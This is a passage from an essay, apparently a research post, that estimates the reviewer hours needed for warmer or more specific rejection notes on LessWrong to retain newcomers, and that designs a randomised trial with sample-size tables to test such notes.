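Suppose 1,000 people submit a first post, moderators reject half of the posts, and a better response raises the share of rejected newcomers who return by 2 to 8 percentage points. The forum would then keep 10 to 40 more people. Two points is close to the estimated benefit of a mentor's reply on Wikipedia, and eight is close to the estimated harm of reverting a good-faith newcomer's edit there.

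The table shows the reviewer time required if 2% or 10% of these people later do useful research. It assumes that a better response takes reviewers either 20 extra minutes per rejected post (167 hours in total) or an extra hour (500 hours).

| Rise in return rate | Share who later do useful research | Extra researchers | Hours per extra researcher, at 20 minutes a reply | Hours per extra researcher, at one hour a reply |
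|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 2% | 0.2 | 833 | 2,500 |
| 2 pp | 10% | 1 | 167 | 500 |
| 8 pp | 2% | 0.8 | 208 | 625 |
| 8 pp | 10% | 4 | 42 | 125 |

The true result is probably closer to the first row than the last. A better note would gain 8 points only if it undid all the estimated harm of a rejection, even though the post stays rejected. The newcomers a better note keeps are also those who were close to leaving, and they may be less likely than other returning newcomers to go on to do research. In the mentor study, a reply raised the share of newcomers who made at least 10 edits within a year by 2.1 points. The estimated gain in the share who made at least 500 edits was only 0.4 points and could be due to chance.

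Spending even 2,500 hours could be worthwhile if the extra researcher then worked in AI safety for five years, or roughly 9,000 hours. But some of these people would have entered the field anyway through a course or a job. If only one in five would otherwise have stayed out, each researcher the field gains takes 12,500 hours rather than 2,500, or about 4,200 rather than 833 with the shorter replies. A beginner's hour is also usually worth less to the field than a senior researcher's.

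Brief, specific notes from moderators therefore look worth trying, but an hour of expert feedback on every rejected post is much harder to justify. By the highest estimate, about 30 new users submit something to LessWrong each day, or about 1,000 a month. If half were rejected, writing each a 20-minute reply would be a full-time job for one person.

Moderators could save time by reusing answers. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that about three-quarters of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of the idea of using one AI to check or help align another. A moderator could write one careful answer to the usual version and send it to everyone who proposes it. The reply would be a template message, but it would still address what the newcomer had written.

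The estimate also assumes that all 500 rejected newcomers wrote their own posts. If three-quarters of the posts were chatbot text and reviewers answered them just as carefully, every cost in the table would be four times as high. An AI detector can spare moderators much of this work, but it may also flag genuine newcomers. *A Letter to the Editor* reports that two detectors flagged three papers written without AI. LessWrong's detector may be more accurate, but each mistake could turn away a newcomer the better note was meant to keep.

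### Testing rejection notes

LessWrong could test different rejection notes without changing which posts it accepts. One standard reason for rejecting a post in its moderation log is that the site has "a particularly high bar for content from new users", but the author can't learn from this what was wrong with the post.

A forum could send half of its rejected newcomers, chosen at random, the current rejection note and the other half a warmer version signed by a moderator. A second random draw would decide whether the note also included two or three sentences about the post's main problem and what to try next. This produces four kinds of note, and both comparisons use everyone in the trial. The design also separates the effect of tone from that of content, which the experiment with Wikipedia warnings could not do.

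Moderators should decide whether to reject a post before the software reveals which note the author will get. Otherwise they might reject borderline posts more readily when they know the author will receive a helpful explanation. They should also record in advance whether the newcomer had a specific question and whether the post seemed to be written by a person. The trial would exclude posts the AI detector rejects automatically.

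LessWrong should also publish its main outcome before the trial starts. A good outcome would be whether moderators accept another post or comment from the same person within six months of the note. Counting every new submission would count persistent spammers as successes. Moderators who judge the later submissions should not know which note the author received. The analysis should include people who never open their note, because better wording can't help them and the forum needs to know the effect on everyone. Because everyone receives a note, the six months start at the same point for all groups, which avoids the main difficulty in the mentor study.

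The table shows how many rejected newcomers a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance threshold.

| Return rate with the current note | Increase to detect | Rejected newcomers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 pp | About 7,700 |
| 20% | 2 pp | About 13,000 |
| 10% | 8 pp | About 580 |
| 20% | 8 pp | About 890 |

If LessWrong rejected ten eligible newcomers a day, a trial large enough to detect a 2-point gain would take between two and four years. A 1,000-person trial would take just over three months. It would almost certainly detect an 8-point gain, but if 10% of newcomers normally return, it would miss a 2-point gain about five times in six. A short trial could therefore show whether specific notes produce a large gain, and the forum could then decide whether a smaller one is worth years of further testing.

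Research careers would be a better measure of success than forum activity, but they are too rare to be the main outcome. Suppose better notes doubled the share of rejected newcomers who later do research, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Detecting that increase would take about 23,000 people, or more than six years of rejections at ten a day. LessWrong could still survey participants after a year to find out how many had taken a course or applied for a job in AI safety. This would show whether people who left the forum were still pursuing the field.

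Testing the prediction about silence would require a separate trial. LessWrong could ask volunteers to reply to a random half of accepted first posts that still had no comments after two days. The trial could also compare the benefit for newcomers who had specific questions with the benefit for those who did not know what to work on. But detecting a 2-point difference between these benefits would take about four times as many people as detecting a 2-point benefit overall, even if the groups were the same size.
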